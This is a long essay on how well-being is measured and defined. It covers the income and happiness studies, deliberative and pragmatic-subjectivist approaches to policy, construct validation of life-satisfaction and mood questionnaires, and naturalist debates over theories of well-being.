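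People with higher incomes placed themselves higher on the ladder at every level of income. Those with household incomes above $120,000 a year placed themselves 0.23 of a step above those with $90,000 to $120,000, who were 0.23 of a step above those with $60,000 to $90,000. Good feelings also became more common with income at first, and sadness, worry and stress less common, but the highest income group did no better on these measures than the one below it. Kahneman and Deaton inferred that daily emotion stopped improving at about $75,000.

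On these results, whether households above $75,000 gain any well-being from a higher income depends entirely on the conception chosen.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, instead used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" at random moments of their waking day. They gave 1,725,994 answers on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Average feeling rose steadily with the logarithm of income, so the difference in feeling between households on $20,000 and $60,000 was about the same as between households on $60,000 and $180,000. The slope was 0.109 for incomes up to $80,000 and 0.110 above that, with no sign of levelling off.

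Killingsworth suspected that some studies found a plateau because they used yes-or-no questions. Someone who had a fairly nice day and someone who had a wonderful one will both answer yes to a question about enjoyment. In those studies, even the poorest people gave the highest possible score for good feeling in over 70 per cent of their responses, so richer people had little room to score higher. In his own data, only 5.5 per cent of responses were at the top of the scale.

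Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Deaton did not take part. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalysed the phone data, looking separately at more and less happy people within each income group. At the 15th percentile, where 15 per cent of people with similar incomes are less happy, feelings improved with income up to $100,000 (a slope of 1.90) and hardly at all beyond it (0.34, statistically indistinguishable from zero). In the middle of the distribution, feelings improved steadily across the income range, and at the 85th percentile they improved faster above $100,000. The researchers suggest that the misery left at high incomes may come from causes such as heartbreak, bereavement and depression, which money doesn't cure.

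Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers concluded in 2023 that the 2010 questions, labeled as measures of emotional well-being, had measured unhappiness. They compared the questions to a test of mental function that nearly all healthy old people pass, which can show how severe someone's dementia is but not which of two healthy people has the better memory. If Kahneman and Deaton had written that unhappiness stops falling at an income of $75,000, they would have been describing the unhappy minority, and readers would have had no grounds to infer that happier people gain nothing from a higher income.

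Most of the apparent clash of values was therefore a dispute about data. In Killingsworth's data, people with higher incomes on average both feel better and are more satisfied with their lives, so a hedonist and a believer in life satisfaction can agree on the direction of the relationship, though they can still disagree about its size. Income correlated at 0.17 with satisfaction and only 0.09 with feeling. Median happiness differed by about five points on a 100-point scale between people with incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. A government that cares about satisfaction still has a somewhat stronger reason to want higher incomes than one that cares about feeling, but the difference is one of degree and much smaller than Alexandrova had in mind.

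The evidence is less settled than the joint paper's subtitle, "A conflict resolved", suggests. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from the phone data. Their method also let happiness jump suddenly at the threshold, and a sudden jump among the unhappiest 15 per cent does not fit their explanation. This is a good reason for caution about where, or whether, the unhappy stop benefiting from higher income, though it does not affect the finding that happiness rises with income on average. That finding has other problems. Killingsworth's participants were volunteers with a median age of 33, though he argues that they resemble the population because their incomes and life satisfaction follow the usual pattern. According to *Money Does Not Always Buy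 Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy*, other researchers found no relation between income and daily happiness in the American Time Use Survey, and a similar result in a German panel. Killingsworth's repeated reports on a continuous scale are probably the better measure of feeling, but his sample is less representative than the Gallup one. All of these studies compare different people, so none of them shows how anyone would feel after a pay rise.

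Another value judgment appeared once the data improved. If a government cares mainly about average feeling, higher incomes seem worth having at every level. If it cares most about the unhappiest fifth, and the flattening is real, it should look for something other than money to help those in that group who already have $100,000. Kahneman and Deaton anticipated this in 2010, when they remarked that fewer people would object to a policy of reducing suffering than to one of making happy people happier. People who agree about what well-being is can still disagree about whose well-being comes first, and checking a finding against rival conceptions of well-being will not reveal that disagreement.

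### Putting the choice to the people affected

The English commuting finding fails the check, because longer commutes went with more strain but, for most workers, no less satisfaction. In such a case, Alexandrova would have the minister organise a deliberative poll, which political scientists already use for questions such as whether to have a minimum wage. Experts brief a representative sample of the public, who then discuss the question in small groups with trained moderators, and the organisers compare the participants' opinions before and after. Alexandrova would have the groups consider the moral and practical advantages of different conceptions of well-being and try to agree under rules they choose themselves.

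The minister would need to invite scholars who study different approaches to well-being, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use the results, and a representative sample of the people the policy will affect. These people could learn from one another. The researchers know that many commuters seem to trade strain for better jobs or housing. A nurse who commutes because she can't afford to live near her hospital might reply that this describes her situation poorly. The group could then decide to count strain separately, or to give it more weight for people who had little choice.

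Medical researchers already do something like this. They have questionnaires about the subjective well-being of British people with Parkinson's disease and of adults with diabetes, and Alexandrova notes on The Brains Blog that much of the work of developing such scales is consulting the patients. A doctor might think first of tremor, for instance, while patients might care more about whether they can eat in a restaurant without embarrassment. But it is harder to find one standard for a whole country, because its people have less in common than people with the same illness. When the UK's statistics office consulted the public on a national measure, it largely settled the arguments by including as many items as it practically could.

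Joint design of this kind is expensive. Alexandrova says that developing and validating the medical scales takes enormous resources, and she admits that her own deliberative exercises would be costly and hard to carry out, with uncertain results. She leaves open whether they are a rational bet overall, but thinks it would be wrong not to try. The expense seems easier to justify for an official statistic that governments will use for decades than for a single commuting study.

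### Following people's own standards

The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius offer another way to settle the standard, which they call pragmatic subjectivism. On this view, public policy should promote well-being as the people affected conceive it, whichever theory of well-being is true. An Aristotelian minister may believe that the painter's solitary life is going badly, but she should still help the painter by the painter's own standards, perhaps with cheaper studios, and not interfere in the painter's relationships.

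The view is easily confused with Alexandrova's, since both give ordinary people a say and neither assumes that people are always right about their own good. They differ over the role of experts. On Alexandrova's view, scientists and philosophers in a deliberative poll help decide what counts as well-being for the purpose at hand. For a pragmatic subjectivist, the scientists' main task is to find out what people value and what would help them get it.

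Some income research supports paying attention to what people value. Killingsworth asked his participants how important money was to them. The association between income and feeling was over four times as steep among those who rated money's importance one standard deviation above average as among those who rated it one standard deviation below (0.149 against 0.035). A policy that treats money as equally good for everyone would ignore that difference.

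But the same data show why relying on people's own standards might be risky. Low earners felt better if they thought money was unimportant. Some may never have cared about it, and others may have stopped wanting what they could not get. A policy that simply followed their priorities would give the least help to the people who had adjusted most successfully to having little. The same problem arises with the young man raised in a monastery, who values the only life he knows.

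A pragmatic subjectivist can answer part of this. What people value is different from how satisfied they say they are. A mother who has made her peace with poverty may still care a great deal about her children's health, and policy should then promote it. Poor people also don't generally report that they are fine. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, 38 per cent of people in households with less than $1,000 a month reported sadness or worry on a day without a headache, and 70 per cent on a day with one. In households with at least $3,000 a month, the figures were 19 and 38 per cent. But the subjectivist's reply fails if a mother's values have shrunk too, and she no longer thinks schooling matters for girls like her daughter. Deliberation has more to offer her, because she might meet people who expected more and change her mind. It could also go badly if she says little in a room full of confident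 professionals.

Majorities can impose their values just as scientists can. Alexandrova claims only that the result of a deliberation has some legitimacy, and that it deserves the trust of people whose views were heard and are "admissible in a democracy". Somebody has to decide which views are admissible before the discussion starts. And a commuter who argued for counting strain, and lost, will still have her well-being measured by a standard she rejects. Pragmatic subjectivism judges each person's well-being by her own standard, which avoids this problem for policies that can vary from person to person, such as a grant that people may spend as they like. But a railway line can't vary in that way, so the problem returns when the minister has to weigh one commuter's standard against another's.

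Consultation can also go wrong by giving the experts too much influence or too little. Alexandrova says this depends on the proportion of scientists in the group, how the group reaches its decision and the limits on the powerful. She thinks these questions are hard but solvable. The income studies suggest a further difficulty. Suppose a well-run deliberative poll had met in 2012 to decide whether a national measure should emphasise satisfaction or daily feeling. Its briefing would probably have included the finding, from two of the most respected researchers in the field, that feelings stop improving at an income of $75,000. However carefully the participants discussed their values, they would still have needed someone to tell them that a yes-or-no question about enjoyment cannot distinguish a pleasant day from a wonderful one.

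## What does validating a questionnaire show?

Psychologists use a standard procedure called construct validation to look for faults in a questionnaire, such as a question too crude to tell a pleasant day from a wonderful one. A construct is the attribute that researchers want a questionnaire to measure, such as life satisfaction. They validate the questionnaire by checking whether people's answers fit, statistically, with what is already known about that attribute. *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron 2016) divides the procedure into three stages, in which researchers define the construct, choose the questions and scoring method, and test the questionnaire on people.

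The Satisfaction With Life Scale is a convenient example because it is short and much research depends on it. In *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2019), a critical post on his blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack counted close to 10,000 citations of the article that introduced the scale.

### From 48 statements to one factor

Diener and colleagues defined life satisfaction as a judgment in which a person compares her circumstances with a standard she sets for herself. They thought people value things like health and energy differently, so they wanted an overall judgment from each person rather than a sum of her satisfaction with areas such as health and work.

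The questionnaire started with 48 items and was cut to ten, then to five. Respondents rate how much they agree that their life is close to their ideal, that its conditions are excellent, that they are satisfied with it, that they have got the important things they want, and that they would change almost nothing if they could live it again.

The team gave the scale to 176 students and ran a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for the correlations between people's answers to different questions. If people who agree with one statement usually agree with the other four, a single factor is enough. In this study, one factor accounted for 66 per cent of the total variance in the five answers.

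To see what a share of 66 per cent means, suppose for simplicity that every pair of the five items has the same correlation, r. Each item is rescaled to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 5. The largest component is the sum of the five answers, suitably scaled. Its variance is 1 + 4r, because each item contributes 1 for itself and r for each of the other four, so its share of the total is (1 + 4r)/5. If the answers were uncorrelated, r would be 0 and the share would be 20 per cent. A share of 66 per cent requires 1 + 4r = 3.3, so r is about 0.58.

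The real items were less uniform. Their loadings, which are their correlations with the factor, ranged from 0.84 for "close to my ideal" to 0.61 for "change almost nothing". Diener and colleagues also reported an internal consistency of 0.87, measured by Cronbach's alpha. This adds little to the factor result, because both mostly reflect how strongly the answers correlate with each other. For five items that all correlate equally, at r, alpha is 5r/(1 + 4r), which comes to 0.87 when r is 0.58.

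This arithmetic doesn't depend on the statements being about lives. Suppose we replaced "life" with "house" throughout and gave the new scale to homeowners. People who thought their house was close to their ideal would usually be satisfied with it too, and a single factor would probably account for about as much of the variance. The answers would also correlate if some respondents simply tended to choose high numbers. A strong single factor is a good reason to add the five answers into one total, but it doesn't show what the answers measure. Researchers sometimes treat it as evidence of that too. *Psychiatric health of Icelandic adults 40 years or older*, for instance, cites a one-factor solution as support for the scale's construct validity.

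The pattern is fairly stable across populations. In *Psychometric properties of the Satisfaction with Life Scale (SWLS)*, López-Ortega, Torres-Castro and Rosas-Carrasco (2016) studied 13,220 Mexicans aged 50 or older and found that one factor explained 54 per cent of the variance. The item "Change almost nothing" again had the lowest loading, 0.61.

That loading is high enough for most psychologists to keep the item. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, an archive of research results, leaves it out on the grounds that the answer does not necessarily show whether someone likes the life she actually lives. A contented accountant, for example, might want to be a sailor if she could live again. No loading could have shown this problem, so someone had to read the sentence and think about who might reject it.

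### Comparing the scale with other evidence

Researchers then compare scores on the questionnaire with scores on other measures. Diener and colleagues expected their scale to agree closely with other questions about life as a whole, and it did. Schimmack reports correlations of 0.62 and 0.66 with a ladder question like the one Kahneman and Deaton used, and of 0.68 and 0.62 with a scale running from "delighted" to "terrible". As Diener's team expected, scores agreed less well with measures of feeling or self-esteem. People who took the scale twice gave similar answers, with a correlation of 0.82.

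They also wanted evidence that did not come from questionnaires, so they compared the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois with ratings from an extended interview. The correlation was 0.43, which Alexandrova and Haybron call adequate by the standards of the discipline. The scores and the interview ratings therefore shared about 18 per cent of their variation (0.43 squared). With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.2 and 0.6.

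Alexandrova, in *Is Well-being a Number?*, complains that psychologists mostly test well-being questionnaires against similar questionnaires or readily observable behaviour. The practice can also be circular. *Psychometric properties of the Arabic Perceived Digital Well-Being Scale* tests a new scale partly against the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Diener's team had tested against older scales.

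In *Subjective Well-Being*, Sandvik, Diener and Seidlitz followed 136 college students over a semester and combined the students' own reports with other evidence, including reports from family and friends. A single factor underlay both kinds of measure. This is good evidence that the scales measure something about people beyond how they tend to answer questionnaires, though that could as easily be a cheerful temperament as a judgment about their lives.

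### Faults by the scale's own standard

Schimmack thinks the evidence for the scale is much weaker than psychologists usually assume. He worries about halo bias, a lasting tendency to see everything about oneself in a good or bad light. People who see themselves in a good light would choose high numbers on all five statements, do so again a month later, and make a good impression on an interviewer. The scale could then show high internal consistency, stable scores and agreement with interviewers even if respondents had never considered how their lives were going.

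Psychologists ask how much of the variation in scores is valid, meaning that it reflects the thing they want to measure. A correlation between two sources can fit more than one answer. In research by Frank Andrews and Stephen Withey in 1976, people's own ratings and their friends' ratings correlated at 0.32. If the errors in the two sources are unrelated, the correlation equals the square root of the two valid shares multiplied together. Andrews and Withey concluded that 65 per cent of the variation in people's own ratings was valid, and 15 per cent of the variation in other people's. These shares fit the correlation, since √(0.65 × 0.15) is about 0.31, but so does a valid share of about 30 per cent for both.

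A third source of ratings can show whether people or their informants are more accurate. Schimmack and two colleagues used people's own ratings and those of two informants, and found no sign that people rated their own lives more accurately than the informants did. On that basis, only about 30 per cent of the variation in self-ratings is valid.

This is probably too pessimistic, because the method can count as valid only what the informants can also see. The painter's sister may know that the painter sleeps badly and has no money, but not how the painter weighs this against her work. The scale is meant to measure the painter's private judgment, yet the calculation would count much of it as error. Schimmack's position is also milder than these figures suggest, since a later post on Replication Index calls the scale "a valid measure of subjective wellbeing".

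Schimmack's other argument concerns the weights that people give to parts of their lives. If a woman cares far more about her family than her job, her satisfaction with her family should affect her overall verdict on her life more than her satisfaction with her job does. Researchers have tested this by asking people how satisfied they are with each part of life and how important it is to them. Averages of the satisfaction ratings weighted by importance predict overall satisfaction no better than plain averages. Schimmack suggests that people may not know what is important to them, or that their overall verdicts may not really be evaluations of their circumstances.

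Another explanation is that most people's ratings do not vary enough for importance weights to matter much. Suppose someone rates her family 8, her health 7 and her work 6, and gives them importance weights of 5, 4 and 3. Her weighted average is 7.2 and her plain average is 7. Comparing the two averages is therefore a weak test of whether people use such weights.

People rate health as the second most important part of their lives. Yet in the studies by Andrews and Withey, satisfaction with health accounted for only 1 per cent of the variation in people's overall judgments of their lives, after allowing for other parts of life. Either health matters much less to people than they think, or they leave it out when they judge their lives overall.

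Translation can also cause faults. *Cross-cultural validity of four quality of life scales* compared the United States with Russia, and Norway with Greenland, and found some evidence that cultural differences might distort scores on the scale, so a Russian's score of 20 may not mean the same as an American's.

These critics all accept Diener's definition. He wanted to measure how people evaluate their lives by their own standards, and they doubt that his scale does so. Someone who thinks life satisfaction has nothing to do with well-being could raise the same objections. The faults they describe are statistical, and psychologists could in principle fix them with better questions and more informants. A hedonist would still think that a perfect measure of the painter's satisfaction was a poor measure of her well-being.

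### Why the method is sound in principle

Alexandrova and Haybron are concerned with problems that would survive such repairs. They begin by setting out the logic that psychologists follow, usually without stating it. A measure of a construct is valid to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. A plausible theory of the construct inspired the measure.
2. People's answers reveal that the measure tracks the construct.
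3. Other knowledge about the construct is consistent with the way scores vary from one context to another.

For the Satisfaction With Life Scale, Diener's definition is meant to meet the theoretical condition, and the factor analysis is evidence that people's answers track a single thing. The interviews and comparisons with other measures test whether scores vary as they should.

In a 1955 article, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that we can measure an unobservable attribute only by knowing how it is connected with other things. Anxiety, for example, should rise before an examination and fall after it, and anxious people should sleep worse. Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of lawlike connections a nomological network. Validating a measure of anxiety means testing this network. If scores don't rise before examinations, something is wrong with either the questionnaire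 or the theory.

Validating an anxiety questionnaire can seem circular, since psychologists use their beliefs about anxiety to check the measure and the measure to check their beliefs. Alexandrova and Haybron reply that physical measurement works similarly. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch, and later used thermometers to correct touch. Scientists adjust the concept and the instrument to each other until both fit the evidence.

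Some measurement theorists want a stricter foundation for questionnaires. We can lay rods side by side and end to end, and prove that numbers represent their lengths faithfully, but we can't compare two people's satisfaction this way. Alexandrova and Haybron leave open whether questionnaires need such a foundation, but think that a reliable scale that agrees with background knowledge should be enough.

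The method also lets surprising results count against a measure. In 1996, research seemed to show that people adapt so completely to good and bad events that their happiness hardly changes in the long run. Alexandrova and Haybron think psychologists had to either find a theory that made sense of this, for instance that each person has a "set point" to which she returns, or suspect their measures.

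### Two valid measures with opposite implications

In practice, they argue, psychologists can make almost any result look unsurprising. Common sense about well-being includes both the belief that money buys happiness and the belief that it doesn't. If measure A correlated at 0.4 with good relationships and 0.2 with income, and the figures for measure B were reversed, a psychologist could call both patterns plausible and accept both measures as valid.

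Alexandrova and Haybron discuss a 2010 article by Diener, Weiting Ng, James Harter and Raksha Arora, who used a global survey to compare people's evaluations of their lives with their feelings. Evaluations were more closely related to material prosperity, and feelings to what the researchers called psychosocial prosperity, which included whether people had been treated with respect the day before, had friends to count on, had learned something new, or had chosen how to spend their time.

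Some researchers have concluded that evaluations are the better measure, because they are more sensitive to income, good government and other circumstances that interest policymakers. Alexandrova and Haybron ask why a stronger correlation with those things should make a measure better. If hedonism is true, well-being may depend less on such circumstances than governments suppose. Or respect and friendship may be the circumstances that matter most, in which case measures of feeling do better. We cannot tell from statistical tests which of these readings is right.

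A psychologist could object that the two measures don't compete. One is a valid measure of how people judge their lives and the other of how they feel, so they can rank the same people differently, just as height and weight do. Alexandrova and Haybron recognize this objection and answer that researchers often present both as general measures of well-being. This seems right, but it narrows their criticism. Construct validation can work perfectly well for life satisfaction and for feeling. The mistake is to assume that a valid measure of life satisfaction is therefore a valid measure of well-being, which requires a further argument about what is good for people.

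### How statistics chose the mood words

Their other criticism is about which questions get onto a questionnaire. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, or PANAS, is a popular measure of mood that David Watson, Lee Anna Clark and Auke Tellegen published in 1988. Respondents rate how well each of 20 words describes their feelings. The list includes "interested", "excited", "strong", "alert", "determined" and "attentive". It does not include joy, cheerfulness, sadness, tranquillity or anxiety, though "nervous" and "afraid" are close to anxiety.

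Watson and his colleagues chose the words in PANAS statistically, not by how much the feelings matter. They started with a long list of English mood words and used factor analysis to shorten it, stopping when a longer list would not have given appreciably different results. Alexandrova and Haybron say that PANAS therefore measures, roughly, how many English mood words from a statistically selected list apply to a person. A measure built this way may miss peace of mind if the language has few words for it. It can also include a word like "attentive" because of its distinctive correlations, however little the feeling matters, though few people would put "attentive" ahead of "joyful" in a list of the feelings that matter most in life.

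The missing words probably matter little when a study compares the average mood of large groups. If people who feel enthusiastic and excited are nearly always joyful as well, asking about joy would hardly change anyone's score. They matter more for people who do not follow this pattern. The painter is determined, attentive and inspired whenever she is in her studio, so she would score well on positive mood even if she had felt no joy for months. Omitting them also matters when a policy affects some feelings more than others. A programme that made an anxious town calmer, but no more alert or excited, might look like a failure if judged by the positive words.

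Alexandrova and Haybron accept that PANAS is useful and may even be a reasonable measure of well-being, but they object that nothing in how it was constructed gives us reason to think it is one. As an example of a better reason, they mention Haybron's theory of happiness, which sorts emotional states into responses to security, opportunity and success. Someone who accepted that theory would ask about calm and anxiety because they reflect whether a person feels safe. Psychologists have sometimes raised similar concerns. Ryff (1989) complained that assessments of well-being measures had focused largely on their reliability and validity.

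### How would anyone test normative validity?

Alexandrova and Haybron propose adding a fourth condition, normative validity, to the three that psychologists already use. It requires a measure to respect what is important about its construct. A measure of happiness is normatively valid to the extent that it respects the importance of happiness for well-being, which is what the researchers ultimately care about.

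A measure can fail this condition in two ways. Most theories of well-being give good feeling some importance, but the words in PANAS may not cover the feelings that matter. The statements in the Satisfaction With Life Scale fit their construct well, but philosophers disagree about how much life satisfaction matters. Rewriting the questions could help with PANAS, but it would not settle whether life satisfaction is worth measuring.

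At a minimum, they think it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being makes its construct important, and that articles on validation should at least briefly discuss whether one does. Authors would then have to explain why they ask about alertness and not about joy. But this would not eliminate many measures, because there are so many theories of well-being that a determined author could usually find one to suit her questionnaire.

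A more demanding test would be to find out what people in a town care about most and check whether the questionnaire covers it. Andrews and Withey, whose book Schimmack reviews on Replication Index, wanted indicators of well-being to cover all the most important concerns of the population. Some measures would fail this test. But it would establish what the townspeople think is important, so it suits a pragmatic subjectivist better than someone who thinks people can be wrong about their own good.

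Researchers could also write down, before collecting any data, which people ought to score low on a good measure, and then check whether they do. If recently bereaved parents scored as high as everyone else, almost any theorist would reject the measure. Similarly, Alexandrova and Haybron say that psychologists should ideally decide, before testing an instrument, which things it ought to correlate with most strongly. This would make it much harder for psychologists to declare any pattern plausible after the fact.

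Researchers cannot present as a finding something they decided in advance. If a team rejects every measure on which money matters more than friendship, it cannot then claim to have discovered that friendship matters more. It would do better to test measures against cases that nobody disputes, such as bereavement, and leave open whether money or friendship matters more. But undisputed cases will not settle the disputed ones. Bereaved parents presumably feel worse and are less satisfied with their lives, so a measure of feeling and a measure of satisfaction would both pass, and the team would still have to decide which to use for the painter. Some philosophers, known as naturalists, think that more evidence about people could help even with that decision.

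## Could better evidence settle what well-being is?

The naturalists' best argument extends the comparison between questionnaires and thermometers. People built thermometers long before they had a theory of temperature, then revised both the instrument and the concept, using each to correct the other.

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls this process epistemic iteration. As Lange and Grünbaum (2023) explain in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, scientists adopt a system of beliefs and measuring procedures and keep it until they have a better one. But they also assume that it is wrong somewhere, and use its own results to find out where. Then they correct the system and repeat the process.

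These corrections can change a concept as well as an instrument. On a cold morning, a metal railing feels much colder than the wooden bench beside it, though a thermometer gives the same reading for both. People learned to distinguish how cold a thing is from how cold it feels, rather than deciding that thermometers don't work on metal.

Research on well-being may be at an early stage of the same process. It started with a vague idea and crude questionnaires, and researchers have already corrected at least one mistake, when the phone data on income showed that yes-or-no questions about the previous day had measured unhappiness rather than emotional well-being in general. In *Well-Being Coherentism*, Hersch (2020) argues that the field should work this way deliberately. He thinks philosophers have tended to put theories before measures, while social scientists have refined their measures without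 any philosophical foundation. By coherentism he means adjusting theories and measures to each other.

The analogy holds in one important respect, because nobody can inspect a person's well-being directly and compare it with her score. Researchers therefore have to test their questionnaires and their ideas about well-being together. They might learn something this way that reflection alone would not show, such as whether the things we call well-being usually occur together.

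The analogy with temperature also fails because nothing in the concept of temperature requires that temperature be worth having. If physicists had found that what thermometers track is of no value to anyone, it would still have been temperature, whereas if psychologists found this about what their best questionnaires track, we would conclude that they had not been measuring well-being. Fumagalli (2022) makes this objection to those who cite the history of physics in *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*.

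Naturalists can reply that health is worth having too, and medicine has still taught us much about what health is. People with high blood pressure often feel well, and it took research to show that they are not healthy. This is a fair reply, but doctors worry about high blood pressure because it leads to strokes, which everyone already thought were bad for people. The evidence extended that judgment to high blood pressure. The philosopher Michael Bishop hopes psychology will do more, by helping to decide between rival theories of what is good for people.

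### Well-being as a causal network

Bishop (2012), in *The Network Theory of Well-Being*, imagines a woman named Felicity, who has a happy relationship, close friends, a sport she enjoys and a successful career. Bishop thinks cause and effect unites these parts of her life, whereas a hedonist would say they are all good for her because they give her pleasure. Success at work makes Felicity more confident and optimistic, which helps her succeed further. Her friends' support makes her more trusting and generous, which makes her a better friend. Bishop calls this kind of self-sustaining web of feelings, attitudes, traits and successes a positive causal network, and on his theory, having well-being consists in being in one.

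A network is positive if it contains relatively many states that feel good, lead to states that feel good, or are valued by the person or her culture. It is stronger if it could survive harder circumstances. People who lack a complete network can still have fragments of one. A lonely man who laughs at a silent film is better off for it, because such enjoyment could be part of a positive network for him. Friendship is a fragment for most people, but on Bishop's view it would not in itself benefit a misanthrope who cannot thrive with others.

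Much of the evidence that such networks exist comes from ordinary psychology. In laboratory experiments, people in a good mood are more likely to start a conversation with a stranger, and they rate job candidates more highly. Other people judge happy people to be friendlier and more competent. In a study by Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, extraversion predicted good feeling and life satisfaction ten years later. Bishop admits that psychologists could dispute any one of these links, and that his diagram of how friendship, mood and success reinforce each other is idealised, but he thinks there is enough evidence that a network like it exists.

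Bishop identifies well-being with positive networks by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for all the evidence. Part of his evidence is what people ordinarily say about good lives. He doubts that this could ever settle the matter alone, since philosophers disagree about the experience machine and about whether posthumous fame can benefit anyone, and each builds a theory to fit their own intuitions. So he adds the findings of positive psychology. Psychologists define that field either vaguely, as the study of what goes right in life, or with a long list that includes hope, courage, wisdom and good citizenship. Bishop argues that the items on the list belong together because they are all parts of positive networks.

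Bishop's strategy is to "battle to a draw on the commonsense evidence and win on the scientific evidence". The network theory and hedonism usually lead to similar judgments about well-being, because people in strong networks usually feel good. He thinks feeling good may be the best single indicator of a network's strength. But networks include everything positive psychologists study, of which hedonism covers only a part.

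### What makes the network good for its owner?

Bishop later expanded the theory into a book. *The Good Life*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, praises it warmly but asks why its main argument should affect what anyone values. A hedonist asks us to reflect on how obviously pleasure matters, whereas Bishop's decisive argument is that his theory better explains psychologists' results. Someone who has always wanted Aristotelian flourishing for her children may accept that psychologists study networks and still see no reason to want networks for them instead.

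Bishop replies in The Brains Blog's *The Normative and the Descriptive* that a person's well-being is identical to her networks and fragments of networks. Since well-being is valuable for the person who has it, he argues, her networks and fragments are valuable for her. He thinks his critics must accept that well-being is valuable, since they insist on it themselves. The reviewer suggests a similar reply on his behalf, that people already care about something they call well-being, and the science only shows them more clearly what it is.

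The argument is valid, but it will not persuade anyone who cannot see why a network would be worth having, which is the doubt it is meant to remove. Such a person has a reason to reject the first premise. That premise rests on the claim that the theory best accounts for the evidence, and to do that the theory must, among other things, pick out something worth having.

Bishop declines to explain why networks are valuable, because that would require a theory of value, which he thinks would be far more controversial than his account of well-being. He sets aside whether "well-being" could mean the same as a descriptive phrase, because his theory is about well-being itself, not the word. He also declines to show that everyone has a reason to promote their own well-being regardless of what they want, since philosophers do not agree that such reasons exist. He does argue that any normal person would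 be at least somewhat motivated to pursue a life full of things they find pleasant and valuable.

This is surely true, but it shows where the value comes from. Misery can sustain itself too. A depressed man may avoid his friends, feel lonelier as a result, and avoid them all the more. Felicity's network differs from his because it contains more states that feel good or that she or her culture values. These states make a network positive by Bishop's definition, not because psychologists discovered that they do. A hedonist or desire theorist could ask why the network is needed if pleasure and valued things are what make it good. Including what the culture values is especially open to question. In a society that prizes obedience in wives, a wife's obedience would count towards making her network positive even if she hated it.

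The evidence that positive networks exist is better than the evidence that well-being consists of them. The reviewer notes that a desire theorist could accept that they exist and treat them as an important means of getting what one wants. Someone can therefore agree with Bishop about psychology without accepting his theory of well-being.

### Do theories of well-being answer to evidence?

The philosophers Lange and Grünbaum find that the same disagreement underlies the debate about validating questionnaires. They ask whether construct validation could answer a sceptic who doubts that questionnaires measure well-being at all. The philosopher Fred Feldman is one such sceptic. He thinks that even life-satisfaction scales with no technical faults "would still be measuring the wrong thing".

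They distinguish theories that say what well-being consists in from theories that only describe how things associated with it, such as good mood and health, relate to each other. Validation can help with theories of the second kind. Whether it can also test theories of the first kind depends on one's method. A methodological naturalist thinks these theories should be open to revision in the light of data, like theories of anything else in nature. A methodological non-naturalist thinks philosophers should decide between them by careful reflection, using thought experiments and counterexamples. If a non-naturalist imagines someone who is happy but deprived of basic needs, her argument does not depend on whether such people exist, though a naturalist would want to know whether they do.

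Lange and Grünbaum illustrate the difference with students. Suppose researchers believe that students do well by developing their intellectual and other higher capacities, and write a questionnaire about self-discovery. They expect high scorers to be less prone to depression and to spend more time with their friends. Instead, high scorers see less of their friends and are just as prone to depression as anyone else. But a hedonist's questionnaire about pleasant feelings correlates as predicted with satisfaction, income and social life. By the logic of construct validation, hedonism looks like the better theory of students' well-being.

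A non-naturalist can accept all the data and still reject this conclusion. Her theory was that developing their minds is good for people. She can give up the separate prediction that it also protects them from depression. She could even say that the depressed students show how much people may suffer in living a good life.

The two sides conflict even though data never force anyone to revise one particular belief, since researchers can always blame the questionnaire. Lange and Grünbaum point out that validation still requires researchers to be willing to revise the theory if good evidence keeps going against it. Validation can raise our confidence in a theory only if the theory could have failed the test. The non-naturalist does not accept that correlations could ever count against her view of what is good for people, so passing the test gives her no extra confidence. Validation can therefore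 answer the sceptic only if both sides are naturalists.

Naturalists could appeal to the success of epistemic iteration in physics. Lange and Grünbaum think this begs the question, because a non-naturalist can agree that iteration worked for temperature but deny that it suits a partly evaluative concept like well-being. A non-naturalist would count it as progress if scientists built better questionnaires to measure well-being as the most plausible philosophical theory defines it.

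This leaves philosophers with a dilemma. If they accept naturalism, they can answer the sceptic, but they must revise their views of what is good in itself in light of survey data, and many of them think this neglects the evaluative side of well-being. If they reject naturalism, they keep the evaluative side but separate philosophy from science. They then have no convincing answer to the sceptic, and measures of well-being could not justifiably inform policy.

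The second option is less bad than Lange and Grünbaum suggest. A non-naturalist who has become a hedonist by reflection believes that well-being is pleasant feeling, and she can use validation to find out whether a questionnaire measures pleasant feeling. Lange and Grünbaum allow that she might be very positive about such a questionnaire. Her difficulty is that other philosophers have reached different theories by reflection. But naturalists also disagree about what well-being is, and it is not clear that they are any closer to agreement.

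### Who decides when data and theory conflict?

The case of the depressed students best shows how the proposals differ in practice. *Well-Being Coherentism* describes a process in which neither philosophers nor scientists have final authority. Researchers would first have to judge whether the questionnaire or the theory is at fault. If better questionnaires kept giving the same result, researchers would eventually have to revise the theory that students do well by developing their minds.

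Alexandrova, whom Fumagalli also counts as a coherentist, thinks that philosophy should be neither "in the driver's seat" nor "purely a passenger". She favours theories about particular groups, such as children or patients. According to Lange and Grünbaum, she seems to let data revise these theories but not general ones such as hedonism. So the theory of student well-being might have to change, but the general view that human beings flourish by developing their capacities would not. A non-naturalist who holds that general view will ask why it should not apply to students as well.

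Fumagalli also counts Haybron and Tiberius as coherentists. They think that, since philosophers have failed for thousands of years to agree about well-being, officials should not commit themselves to a contested theory when making policy. Under their pragmatic subjectivism, the people affected set the standard, and here those people are the students. If the students value intellectual growth even if it brings some unhappiness, a university should help them achieve it. The correlation with depression would still be useful to students who did not know about it.

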